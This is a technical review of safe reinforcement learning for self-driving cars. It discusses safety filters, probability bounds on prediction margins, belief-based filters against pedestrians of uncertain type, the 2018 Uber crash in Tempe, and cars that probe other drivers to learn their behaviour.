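### A left turn with no collisions in training

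Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, used masking to teach a simulated car to turn at an intersection without signs. Their filter predicts that each other car will keep its present speed, and it draws a region around the predicted position that starts with 2 meters of uncertainty and grows with time. They fitted the growth to past prediction errors, aiming for a margin of six standard deviations. The filter makes a similar prediction for the learner's car at accelerations of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s², and forbids any acceleration that would make the car's region overlap another car's at any moment before the turn is complete. The learner chooses from the remaining accelerations or waits.

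A filter like this could drive the car on its own by going whenever it predicts no collision. Isele and colleagues wanted the car to be more selective about which safe gap it took. They trained one network to avoid making other drivers brake. It earned 1 point for completing the turn and lost 0.1 for every 0.2-second step in which a traffic car braked. Another network earned more the farther the car stayed from the nearest traffic car, and lost points if the turn took longer than 20 seconds.

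Each network trained on 20,000 simulated turns without a collision. The closest the car came to another was 4 meters. After about 7,000 turns, the network trained to keep its distance rarely passed within 10 meters of anyone, but it ran out of time more often. In tests of 1,000 turns, each network did better than the other on its own objective. A fixed rule with a larger margin did much worse than the networks.

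Isele and colleagues then tested the distance-seeking network on a real car making left turns at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. The network had learned only in simulation, and they report no collision or distance figures from the road tests.

The learner made 20,000 simulated turns without a collision, but if the turns were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of 1 in 6,700, or about one collision a week for a car that makes a thousand turns a day. The simulated drivers also braked for the learner, which may partly explain the lack of collisions. Isele and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than others in the field because it assumes that traffic follows a distribution and is not adversarial. It also assumes that each driver makes one broad decision per encounter and then reacts only within limits. A driver who speeds up to close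 the gap may violate these assumptions.

### How much the margin guarantees

Isele and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to turn the margin into a probability. Under this inequality, the probability that a quantity is at least $k$ standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, is at most $1/k^2$. A traffic car that is farther away than predicted is no threat, so they count only errors in the dangerous direction and halve the bound to $1/(2k^2)$.

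Halving is valid only if large errors are equally likely in both directions. Isele and colleagues chose Chebyshev's inequality because the largest error along a path does not follow a normal distribution, but such a maximum is generally not symmetric either. Without symmetry, the correct bound is Cantelli's inequality:

$$P(X - \mu \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

At $k = 3$ this gives 0.10, compared with 0.056 from halving. The actual probability can be as high as 0.10. Suppose that in nine encounters out of ten, the other car ends up 0.67 meters short of its average position, and in the tenth the driver accelerates and the car ends up 6 meters beyond it. The mean error is zero and the standard deviation is 2 meters, so the car reaches the three-sigma limit of 6 meters 10 percent of the time.

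Several cars add to the risk, because the ego car is in danger if any one of them leaves its region. The union bound adds up the separate probabilities, whether or not the drivers influence each other:

| Margin | One car, halved | One car, Cantelli | Five cars, halved | Five cars, Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 5.6% | 10.0% | 27.8% | 50.0% |
| 6σ | 1.4% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 13.5% |

Keeping the five-car risk at 1 percent would require a margin of 15.8 standard deviations with the halved bound, or 22.3 with Cantelli's. With a standard deviation of 2 meters, those margins are 32 and 45 meters. Large errors are probably much rarer than these bounds allow. If errors were normally distributed, a car's error would exceed six standard deviations about one time in a billion, so the lack of collisions is unsurprising even though the bound doesn't explain it.

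The assumption that other drivers protect themselves matters even more. Isele and colleagues give an example with a margin of 15 meters and random noise with a standard deviation of 3 meters. The other driver moves 8 meters away from the conflict, which increases the margin to 23 meters, or 7.7 standard deviations. If the driver instead moves 8 meters toward the conflict, the margin shrinks to 7 meters, or 2.3 standard deviations. By Cantelli's inequality, the upper bound on the risk then rises from 1.7 to 15.5 percent.

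### Guarding against everything the traffic could do

A filter can avoid assumptions about the distribution of other cars' behavior by computing every place those cars could reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, describes such a filter for highway driving. The learner chooses between changing left, changing right and staying in its lane. For each option, the filter plans a path of up to 2.7 seconds, adds full braking at the end, and checks whether the result overlaps the areas that other vehicles could occupy. Physical limits and traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backward on a highway, restrict those areas. If no option passes, a cruise control with its own safety proof takes over.

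They trained and tested on recordings of German highway traffic, using two types of neural network. They also tried removing the filter after training, and adding it to learners that had trained without one:

| Training | Test | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
| No filter | Filter | 0% | About 87% |
| Filter | Filter | 0% | 75–88% |
| Filter | No filter | 23–27% | Far less often |

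The filter prevented every collision that the ego car would have caused, but the car reached its goal less often. Learners trained with the filter became much more dangerous than the others once it was removed, because masking had kept them from experiencing dangerous situations and their penalties.

Removing a filter doesn't always do such damage. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), learners that lost their shield after 1,000 episodes kept earning more reward than learners that never had one, because the shield had helped them find rare rewards early. Removing the shield gradually worked even better. But higher reward doesn't guarantee safety, and only the learners with an active shield never broke the safety rules.

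The Munich results also suggest that a team with a good simulator can train without the filter and add it before the car goes on the road. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), however, learners that trained under a shield did better than those given one afterward, whose strategies often conflicted with it. This choice exists only in simulation, because a car learning on a real street needs the filter from the start.

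Checking every option slowed training. Each step took 5.46 seconds with the filter and 0.112 seconds without it. Learners with the filter needed only a third as many steps, but their training still took 16 times as long.

The recorded vehicles could not react to the ego car, so Krasowski and colleagues excluded crashes that other vehicles caused, such as rear-end collisions. This is a fair way to judge the filter, but the experiment cannot show how drivers would respond to a cautious car. The researchers also found that in dense traffic, the areas other vehicles might occupy left little free space. Drivers normally get through such traffic by reacting to each other.

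### Adjustable caution behind a fixed check

*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, by Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, reduces the computation the check needs. Its filter, developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, covers only the next decision, a period of 0.3 seconds. It allows for a hidden car just out of view at top speed, a visible car accelerating, the car in front braking, and measurements off by three standard deviations. An action passes if, under all these conditions, the ego car could still stop before the conflict zone or get through it in time. Otherwise, an emergency maneuver takes over, the learner loses a point and the training episode ends.

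A conventional learner became very cautious under this penalty, so Kamran and colleagues trained a learner to predict the whole distribution of future rewards and to rank actions by the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose pulling out earns 1 point nine times in ten and loses 1 point otherwise, while waiting always earns 0.7. With $\alpha = 1$, the learner compares the plain averages, 0.8 and 0.7, and pulls out. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it averages only the worst fifth of outcomes for each action. Half of those outcomes are losses for pulling out, so that action scores 0 and the learner waits. Engineers can change $\alpha$ while the car is driving, without retraining the learner.

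The results below are from simulated intersections with accurate sensors and 30 percent cooperative drivers. The intervention score rises with the number and harshness of emergency maneuvers:

| Policy | Average crossing time | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the fastest permitted action | 7.7 s | 83.6 |
| Adjustable learner, set for speed | 9.8 s | 25.0 |
| Adjustable learner, set for comfort | 11.7 s | 10.0 |
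| Conventional learner | 20.0 s | 10.8 |

The adjustable learner offers a much better compromise, though Kamran and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ and reported the best for each purpose, so the results somewhat overstate its advantage. No policy had a collision, but the simulator cut off measurement errors at three standard deviations, the same limit the check assumes, so the experiment couldn't show what happens with larger errors. Changing $\alpha$ affects only which permitted action the learner prefers, not the check, so a bolder setting makes the ride rougher but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

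### Whether a filtered learner can still find the best policy

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter does not limit how good a learner can become, although researchers have long suspected that filters do. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. The first property means that no policy can earn more reward under the filter than the best safe policy, and the second means that the best safe policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. The best result under the filter therefore equals the best safe result, and any algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in an ordinary environment will also find the best policy in the filtered one.

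A filter that blocks some safe actions loses this guarantee. If it requires a six-second gap where four seconds would be safe, the learner can become very good at using six-second gaps but can't learn to use shorter ones.

In the experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside walls. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked that the car could still stop afterward. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the learner earned at least as much reward as unfiltered learners. Another filter, which used a learned estimate of $V$, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. A stopped car was safe in these tasks because the pillars and walls never moved, but a car stopped in an oncoming lane can still be hit.

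The theorem also assumes that the environment responds to each action in the same way throughout training. This stops being true once commuters learn that the car always brakes. The filter still keeps the car safe as long as they stay within the control bound, but the proof no longer shows that the learner will find the best policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* similarly requires the rule for choosing replacement actions to stay fixed, so updating the filter during training also invalidates the proof.

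Even in an unchanging environment, a learner may fail to find the best policy in practice. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the highest safe acceleration is 2 m/s², the filter turns proposals of 2.5, 4 and 6 m/s² into the same action with the same reward, an effect they call action aliasing. The learner then can't tell which proposal was closest to being safe, or in which direction to improve.

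They compared treating the filter as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, with treating it as the last layer of the policy, which lets the algorithm calculate how the filter alters each action. The best achievable result is the same either way. Aliasing did more harm in the second design, but with suitable remedies that design matched or outperformed the first in a range of tasks. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. At 0.1 points per squared unit, the three proposals lose 0.025, 0.4 and 1.6 points, which trains the learner to propose lower values.

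### When no action is safe

Every guarantee above requires the car to start in a state with a safe action. Even then, it can end up with no safe action if someone exceeds the control bound, a sensor misses a cyclist, or the filter's estimate of $V$ is wrong.

Some fallbacks also work only in certain places. Isele and colleagues' car waits when the filter rejects every acceleration, which is fine behind the line but not halfway across the intersection. Their 20-second limit started only once the filter had found a safe action, so the results don't show how long the car might wait for one in heavy traffic. The Karlsruhe filter handles the middle of the intersection better because its fallback can be to leave the intersection instead of stopping.

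The 2017 shield permits every action once the opponent does something the shield's model rules out. Its proof covers only environments that match the model, so its designers count any situation outside the model as a win for the agent. This makes sense in the proof, but on a street it would remove the protection just when a pedestrian does something unexpected.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note that many teams settle for the weaker goal of not causing a collision, as in RSS. The filter still needs to choose an action when someone else makes a collision unavoidable. It can take the action with the highest $V$, even when all the values are negative. But if the margin measures only distance, $V$ does not reflect how hard the impact would be, so designers should include speed in the margin. Suppose a pedestrian runs out 2 meters in front of a car moving at 5 meters per second. Braking at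 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision, but it reduces the impact speed to 2.2 meters per second.

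## Relaxing the limits as evidence about others comes in

A control bound has to cover everyone who might be at the corner. If a few of them ride Segways, the car must assume that a woman walking slowly toward the curb could suddenly cross at 8 meters per second, even after it has watched her walk for a while. The car loses a lot of time as a result, mostly by being cautious around people who never move fast.

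Tian and colleagues narrowed the bound by dropping paths that were very unlikely under their model. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that methods like this hold the car's belief about the other actor fixed while looking ahead, although on the road the car learns more every fraction of a second. They built a filter that includes this learning in the safety analysis.

### Belief as part of the state

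In the ordinary Isaacs equation, the value $V$ depends only on the physical state $x$. The new filter adds the car's belief $b$, so $V$ depends on the joint state $(x, b)$. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) had already used such a joint state to predict where a person might walk. Hu and colleagues used the joint state in the game between the car and the other actor.

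Each type $\theta$ has its own control bound $\mathcal{D}_\theta$, and the designer chooses a threshold $\varepsilon$. The filter sets aside any type whose probability is below the threshold and guards against the union of the rest:

$$\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x, b) = \bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta) \ge \varepsilon} \mathcal{D}_\theta(x)$$

The agent therefore treats an action as possible if any remaining type could take it. A type's probability only determines whether it remains. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent guards against a type at 21 percent as fully as one at 79 percent.

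The Isaacs equation then changes in two places. The other actor picks the most harmful action from $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ instead of from a fixed set, and the next state includes the car's belief after seeing that action. Each of her actions therefore moves her and changes the car's belief, and the most harmful action is the one whose combined effect is worst for the car.

Where $V$ is zero or more, the car can stay out of the failure set as long as, at every moment, its belief already assigns a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ to some type that could take the person's next action. Hu and colleagues call this condition the inference hypothesis. It is an assumption about how good the car's inference is, and people are physically able to act in ways that violate it.

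A threshold of zero brings back the full worst case, and a higher one gives the car more freedom. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing the inference on a large dataset. The threshold also has to suit the number of types. Nine equally likely destinations each have a probability of about 0.11, so a threshold of 0.2 would exclude them all and leave the bound empty.

### One step with a pedestrian and a Segway rider

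In Hu and colleagues' main example, a car drives along a road that someone is crossing, and the car doesn't know whether she is on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can move in either direction across the road at up to 2 meters per second, while a Segway rider can move in only one direction, at up to 8 meters per second. Suppose that direction is toward the car's path.

In the car's model, the average speed toward the car's path is 0 for a pedestrian and 4 meters per second for a rider, each about the middle of that type's range. Suppose the spread around both averages is 2 meters per second. Under Bayes' rule, seeing her approach at speed $s$ multiplies the odds that she is a pedestrian by $e^{2-s}$.

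She is 6 meters from the car's path, and the car needs 2 seconds to get past her. It starts with a 70 percent belief that she is a pedestrian. Then it sees her approach at 1 meter per second, which multiplies the odds by 2.7:

| | Probability of a rider | Fastest approach in the bound | Distance she could cover in 2 s | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 8 m/s | 16 m | Approach, but only while it can still stop |
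| After | 14% | 2 m/s | 4 m | Pass in front of her |

A type that the filter has excluded can return, because the car keeps updating its probability. Suppose she approaches fast at first, and the probability that she is a pedestrian falls to 15 percent. Riders in this model never go backward, so the car could now pass close behind her. But if she slows to 1 meter per second, the probability rises to 32 percent, and the bound again includes turning around at 2 meters per second. Because a rider can slow down, $V$ already reflects the possibility that she slows, becomes a plausible pedestrian and turns back. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of exactly zero, so a designer has to keep every type's probability above zero.

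In this example, the guarantee does not cover a rider who rolls along at walking pace and then accelerates. Once the filter has set aside the possibility that she is a rider, every speed a pedestrian can reach either makes a pedestrian more likely or leaves the odds unchanged, so the calculation treats her as a pedestrian for good. If she then accelerates to 8 meters per second, she breaks the inference hypothesis and covers the 6 meters in 0.75 seconds. A single observation at that speed would bring the possibility of a rider back into the bound, but if the car observes her every half second, she has only 2 meters left by then.

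### Four ways to use a belief

Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version in which the person moves along a single line. This version has five variables, few enough to solve it on a grid without the errors neural networks would introduce. They ran 1,000 trials per condition with random starting positions, initial beliefs and types. A trial failed if the car hit the person or left the road.

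One comparison method assumes the other actor is of the most likely type. Contingency planning drops types below the threshold and guards against the rest, but it doesn't calculate how the agent's belief will change. Full worst-case planning guards against both types throughout.

| Method | Failures, assumption holds | Average time | Failures, assumption broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
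| Trust the likeliest type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency planning | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Full worst case | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Belief-space filter | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

While the inference hypothesis held, the new filter had no failures and saved 87 percent of the time that trusting the most likely type would have saved compared with planning for the full worst case. Contingency planning used the same threshold but still failed in 31 trials, so the difference comes from the new filter looking ahead at how its belief may change. A car that drops a type without considering that the type may return can drive into a place where it has no safe action when that happens.

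In the other condition, the person could take actions belonging to types with a probability as low as 0.05, although the filter ignored every type below 0.2. The new filter then failed in 33 trials and contingency planning in 37, a difference too small to show which is safer. Guarding against the full worst case still produced no failures because it never relied on the belief. The new filter therefore saves time but puts people at more risk when they act in ways the car had inferred were unlikely.

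Another simulation tested how the methods handle a surprise. The car began 92 percent sure that a person would not cross and gave each of eight other destinations a 1 percent chance, below the threshold of 5 percent. The person crossed anyway and later reversed direction abruptly, which contradicted the car's hypothesis. The new filter restored the destinations it had set aside, and the car using it got past safely. The car that relied on the most likely type hit the person, as did the contingency planner, which had permanently ruled out crossing. The worst-case car stopped and ran out of time.

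### The worst-case filter that failed more often

The full version of the example has 18 variables, with seven for positions and motion, two for the types and nine for possible destinations. That is too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks by repeatedly playing the car against a learned adversary. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) restates the main result from 1,000 trials, in which the belief-space filter was safe in 94.3 percent and completed 99.8 percent. A filter trained by the same method without beliefs was safe in 77.7 percent and completed 37.6 percent.

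"Completed" here appears to mean only that time didn't run out, so a crash could count as a completed trial. The 2023 paper lists failures and time-outs together, and by that count 94.1 percent of cars with the belief-space filter got through safely, compared with 15.4 percent of the others. The same paper reports three more kinds of simulated person:

| Simulated person | Worst-case filter: failed | Worst-case filter: failed or timed out | Belief-space filter: failed | Belief-space filter: failed or timed out |
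|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, exploits the belief, keeps to the hypothesis | 22.3% | 84.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Hostile, exploits the belief, free to break the hypothesis | 8.1% | 84.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Hostile, ignores the belief | 7.4% | 81.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Walks to a destination, somewhat erratically | 5.2% | 54.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) notes that guarding against the most harmful behavior also covers the rest. In theory, then, the worst-case filter should have been safer in every row. The people in the first row used only actions that it was supposed to guard against. An exact version of the filter would never have failed if it started from a safe state, and the worst-case filter had no failures in the five-variable test.

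The neural version only approximates $V$, and the errors show in the table. A person who is free to break the hypothesis can do everything the restricted person can, so a perfect opponent would do at least as much damage with that freedom. Yet the worst-case filter failed less often against the freer person (8.1 percent) than against the restricted one (22.3 percent), so the simulated attackers must have been imperfect too. The filter also did better against the kind of adversary it had trained with, which ignores the belief, than against the restricted one. This looks like overfitting to particular opponents. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains that the training method keeps a leaderboard of past opponents to reduce this problem. *MAGICS* (2024) presents a later method whose training provably converges, but a converged network is still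 an approximation.

Caution probably made matters worse. A wider control bound leaves fewer states with a safe action, and random starting positions may have put the car in states where the worst-case filter had no safe action. A car that hesitates in front of a hostile person for ten seconds also gives that person longer to cause a collision. Leaving the road also counted as a failure, and in a separate demonstration at a simulated intersection, Hu and colleagues' worst-case car swerved so hard to avoid another vehicle that it left the road.

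The second row gives the strongest evidence against the new filter. When the hostile person could violate the inference hypothesis, the belief-space filter failed in more than a third of trials, over four times as often as the worst-case filter. Hu thinks the hypothesis may well be too strong in practice, because inference can lag behind events and designers can choose the thresholds or the types' control sets badly. He recommends switching to a filter without beliefs whenever the inference looks unreliable. He also certifies the belief-space filter statistically, using 20,000 simulated trials, without relying on the hypothesis.

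For ordinary people, the last row matters more, and in that row the belief-space filter was safer and far quicker. But each of those people walked toward one of nine destinations already on the car's list.

### An actor that learned to hide its type

The simulated person learned to hide its type, without being programmed to, because training rewarded it for making the car fail. In one trial it alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a rider, and the car's estimated probability of each type stayed close to 50 percent. Neither probability fell below 20 percent, so the bound still covered both the rider's rush across the road and the pedestrian's retreat, and the car could not safely commit to passing in front or behind.

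The car eventually escaped by steering left, which prompted the person to move in a way that only a pedestrian could. The equation produced this maneuver without a separate instruction to gather information, because $V$ is higher for a car that learns the person's type sooner.

Similar behavior appears in games unrelated to traffic. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), a defender knows which of two assets is worth more and an attacker does not. The defender's best strategy is to divide its resources partly at random, which leaves the attacker with a belief of 53 to 47 percent, the point at which the attacker expects the same payoff from either asset. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated that a person would keep a robot uncertain about their destination for longest by walking in a zigzag.

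Such deception takes some knowledge of how the observer makes inferences. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) notes that earlier work typically assumed that the deceiver knows the observer's inference model. The simulated person had thousands of rounds of practice against the car's model, but a real pedestrian has had no such practice. A commuter could still discover by accident that weaving a little makes the car wait, and keep doing it without knowing why it works.

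### People who are merely ambiguous

An agent cannot tell from a belief near 50 percent whether the person is deceptive or just hard to read. In the example with the Segway, an approach at exactly 2 meters per second fits both types equally well because it is halfway between the two expected speeds. Someone who jogs steadily across the road at that speed gives the car no information about her type, however long it watches. If the belief starts at 50 percent, the filter guards against both types until she has crossed.

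This takes time, but it isn't dangerous in itself. The filter already covers the most confusing sequence of movements its bound allows, so a jogger who isn't trying to confuse it is an easier case. Someone who looks unambiguous and then does something else is more dangerous, like the rider who rolls along at walking pace.

How long ambiguity lasts depends partly on the place. Bajcsy and colleagues modeled a robot in a bookstore that assumed a shopper was heading for the door. They calculated the shortest time in which the robot could become 90 percent confident that she was not behaving as expected. It ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where she started. Near the door, she could quickly show that the model was wrong by walking away from it, but in a cramped corner every path around the shelves also fit the model. A robot should therefore stay cautious for longer in tight spaces.

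A car can crash even when no one misleads it if it stops guarding against a possibility before it has had time to learn what another driver will do. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a left turn in front of an oncoming driver who might go straight or turn. One planner committed to a single forecast after a third of a second. When it started with equal probabilities for the two, the cars collided, overlapping by an average of 0.76 meters at their closest. Another planner waited to commit for the longest time that the driver's behavior could plausibly keep it uncertain, and kept an average gap of 0.55 meters. It also got closer to its destination than a planner that guarded against both possibilities throughout.

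Ambiguity contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then switched repeatedly between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it often predicted that she would stay where she was. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the vehicle was about 23 meters away, and it needed about 27 meters to stop at the hardest braking its software allowed.

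The pedestrian wasn't hiding anything, but the software acted on one classification at a time, much like the method that acts on the most likely type, and discarded its evidence whenever the classification changed. A filter that guarded against every plausible type and kept its evidence would have avoided both mistakes. It would still have needed to include a type that crosses the road away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the system's design did not account for jaywalkers.

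### Learning the limits without a list of types

A car can also learn a driver's control bound directly. *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what a vehicle can do from what its driver is likely to do. Tires might allow 8 m/s² of acceleration or braking, while a cautious driver never exceeds 2 m/s². The method records each driver's actions and fits the smallest set of a given shape that contains them all. It needs no driver types, training data or assumptions about how often each action occurs.

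*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of possible accelerations for each driver that is known to be too small, ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it, and enlarges the set whenever the driver does something outside it. The car plans two paths that share their first 0.4 seconds. One is for making progress, and the other avoids everywhere the drivers could go using accelerations in their sets.

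They tested it on recorded highway traffic in which a driver begins a lane change, pauses, and then abruptly continues as the ego car arrives. The car averaged 19.31 meters per second without a collision. A worst-case version, which assumed accelerations of up to 3 m/s² in every direction, also had no collisions but averaged 15.75. A version that relied on a single forecast averaged 19.86 and crashed in 27 percent of runs. Each method had only 33 runs, all variations on the same lane change, so a true collision rate of nearly 9 percent could still have produced none. The first car also came within 1.48 meters of another vehicle, while the worst-case version never came closer than 6.53.

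Unlike the belief-space filter, which starts cautious and relaxes later, this approach trusts a driver from the start and becomes cautious after a surprise, so it offers the least protection against the first sudden move. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the learned set caught up one time step after a driver became aggressive, but they acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety.

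Yang and colleagues note that a designer can make their method compatible with worst-case analysis by including the most extreme actions in the starting set. But their set can only grow, so a car that starts with those actions never relaxes its limits. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that forgets old observations, which lets the set shrink again. If it remembers only the last 30 observations, a driver who brakes violently and then drives calmly for 30 observations is treated the same as one who has never braked hard.

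## Testing how others respond, and what a test can cost

A car can learn a lot about the people at its corner by watching them, but some traits show only when the car acts. If it always waits, it never finds out whether the oncoming drivers would have let it go first. It could edge forward to see who slows down, but that wastes time if nobody yields, and it may frighten someone, cause a crash or change how people treat the car afterward.

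### What a test is worth

Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally*, scored each action by its long-run payoff and by what it would add to the agent's knowledge of its opponent. Their agent held several models of the opponent, each with a probability, and used them to predict how an action would turn out. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it did better than agents that explored in other ways. Their earlier paper, *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), found that exploration could significantly improve an agent that models its rivals.

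Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also counted how an action changes the others' later behavior. In simplified form, the value of an action $a$ is

$$Q(a, b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a', b') \,\big]$$

Here $b$ contains the agent's beliefs about the game and the others' strategies, and any history the others may be reacting to. After the action and the responses to it, $b$ becomes $b'$. An informative action leads to a $b'$ from which the agent can choose better, and an action that angers a partner leads to a $b'$ with worse prospects. The equation needs no separate bonus for exploring, and it assigns no value to knowledge that would not change any decision.

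### A partner who may never forgive

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10 in total.

Suppose the partner is either an unconditional cooperator or a grim trigger, like the drivers at the one-lane bridge. Both types cooperate as long as the learner does, so the learner can find out which one it faces only by defecting.

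| Learner's plan | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 × 10 = 30 | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| Test by defecting, then keep defecting | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 |

After the test, defecting is the better reply to either type, so the learner never has a reason to go back. If $p$ is the probability of a grim trigger, the test is worth $50 - 36p$ on average, which exceeds 30 whenever $p$ is below 20/36, or about 0.56. At even odds, a learner that maximizes expected value therefore runs the test for an average gain of 2, accepting a 50 percent chance of permanently ruining the relationship and losing 16.

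A learner that limits the chance of permanent loss to 5 percent tests only if $p$ is at most 0.05. At $p = 0.3$, it skips the test and gives up a large gain, 9.2 on average. Like a limit on collisions, this limit has to cover all the learner's tests together. No learner can rule out permanent punishment, so a designer can only decide how often to risk it.

Whether to test depends on $p$, which the learner cannot estimate from a partner who has always cooperated. It could learn more by watching how the partner responds when someone else defects. At $p = 0.3$, a learner that knew the partner's type in advance would expect to earn 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 44, compared with 39.2 from testing. With a tit-for-tat partner, a learner that defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, only 0.7 less than if it had never tested.

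### When the shortcut forgets the damage

Solving the equation exactly is usually infeasible. One of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's approximations takes an action's expected value and adds the expected benefit of learning its true value. They applied this to uncertainty about the game's rewards and transitions, but it would go wrong if a designer extended it to uncertainty about a partner's type. At $p = 0.7$, defecting has an expected value of 24.8. There is a 0.3 chance that its true value is 50, which is 20 more than cooperation's 30, so the approximation adds 6 for a total of 30.8. The learner therefore tests by defecting, although this yields 5.2 less than cooperating on average. The approximation assumes that the learner can return to cooperation after a bad result, and a grim trigger doesn't allow that.

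Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's experiments show how much reward can be lost to exploration even without grudges. In one game, two learners each earn 10 if they settle on either of two good combinations and 2 if they settle on a safe one, but incur a penalty if they aim for different good combinations. With a penalty of 20, algorithms designed to reach a good combination did so in nearly all of 30 runs. They incurred so many penalties on the way that they accumulated less discounted reward than Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's learners, which reached a good combination in only 25 runs in one case and 14 in another. With a penalty of 100 and good prior information about the rewards, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's learners mostly settled for the safe combination.

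This is decent evidence for weighing the downsides of exploration, but it hardly tests how exploration affects others. The learners modeled each other as in fictitious play, which cannot represent a partner who punishes.

### Edging forward to learn about a driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, brought deliberate testing to automated driving. Their car earns a reward for becoming less uncertain about a driver:

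$$H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit when two types are equally likely and 0 when one type is certain. The term $r_{\text{goal}}$ covers the car's ordinary aims, including avoiding collisions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose a self-driving car meets an oncoming driver who is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car waits, attentive drivers slow down 50 percent of the time and distracted drivers 40 percent, so one observation provides, on average, less than 0.01 bits of information about which type the driver is. If the car edges forward, attentive drivers slow down 90 percent of the time and distracted drivers 20 percent, and the average rises to 0.40 bits. Edging forward is more informative because distracted drivers usually don't slow down, but that also makes it dangerous.

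Sadigh and colleagues' car found several such tests by itself: nudging into a neighboring lane, braking in front of a following car, and inching into an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with it, playing a phone game when they were supposed to be distracted. The car was better at telling whether they were distracted than one that only watched them. When a driver turned out to be distracted, the car moved back to its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the intersection.

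The experiment shows that people's reactions are informative, but it doesn't show that the tests are safe. Collision avoidance was one term in a sum, and Sadigh and colleagues chose its weight by trial, so enough expected information could outweigh it. Their model of drivers is also doubtful. They assumed that a driver knows the car's next moves in advance, and they represented distraction as caring less about collisions, when a distracted driver may care a great deal but not be looking. They also assumed that a driver's style stays fixed, though they acknowledged that a defensive driver might become aggressive when probed. They had not tested whether people would accept being probed, and they left safe exploration to later work.

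Later planners address some of these problems. One problem is that a reward for information counts every bit equally, even if the car would wait whatever it learned. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) removes the separate reward, so the robot probes only when its planner predicts that knowing more will improve the outcome. In a simulated merge in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), the car is unsure what another driver will do and accelerates after 0.8 seconds to see how the driver responds. The driver yields, and at 5.2 seconds the car merges ahead without braking. The planner in *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) shifts from testing to driving as further information becomes less valuable.

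That planner and the one in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) also limit the average of the worst few outcomes, much as the Karlsruhe learner did when it ranked actions. This is better than using a plain average, but the car computes those outcomes from its own model, so they don't include drivers the model leaves out. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found in simulation that active probing had advantages over passive learning, but it too assumed a driver who never adapts.

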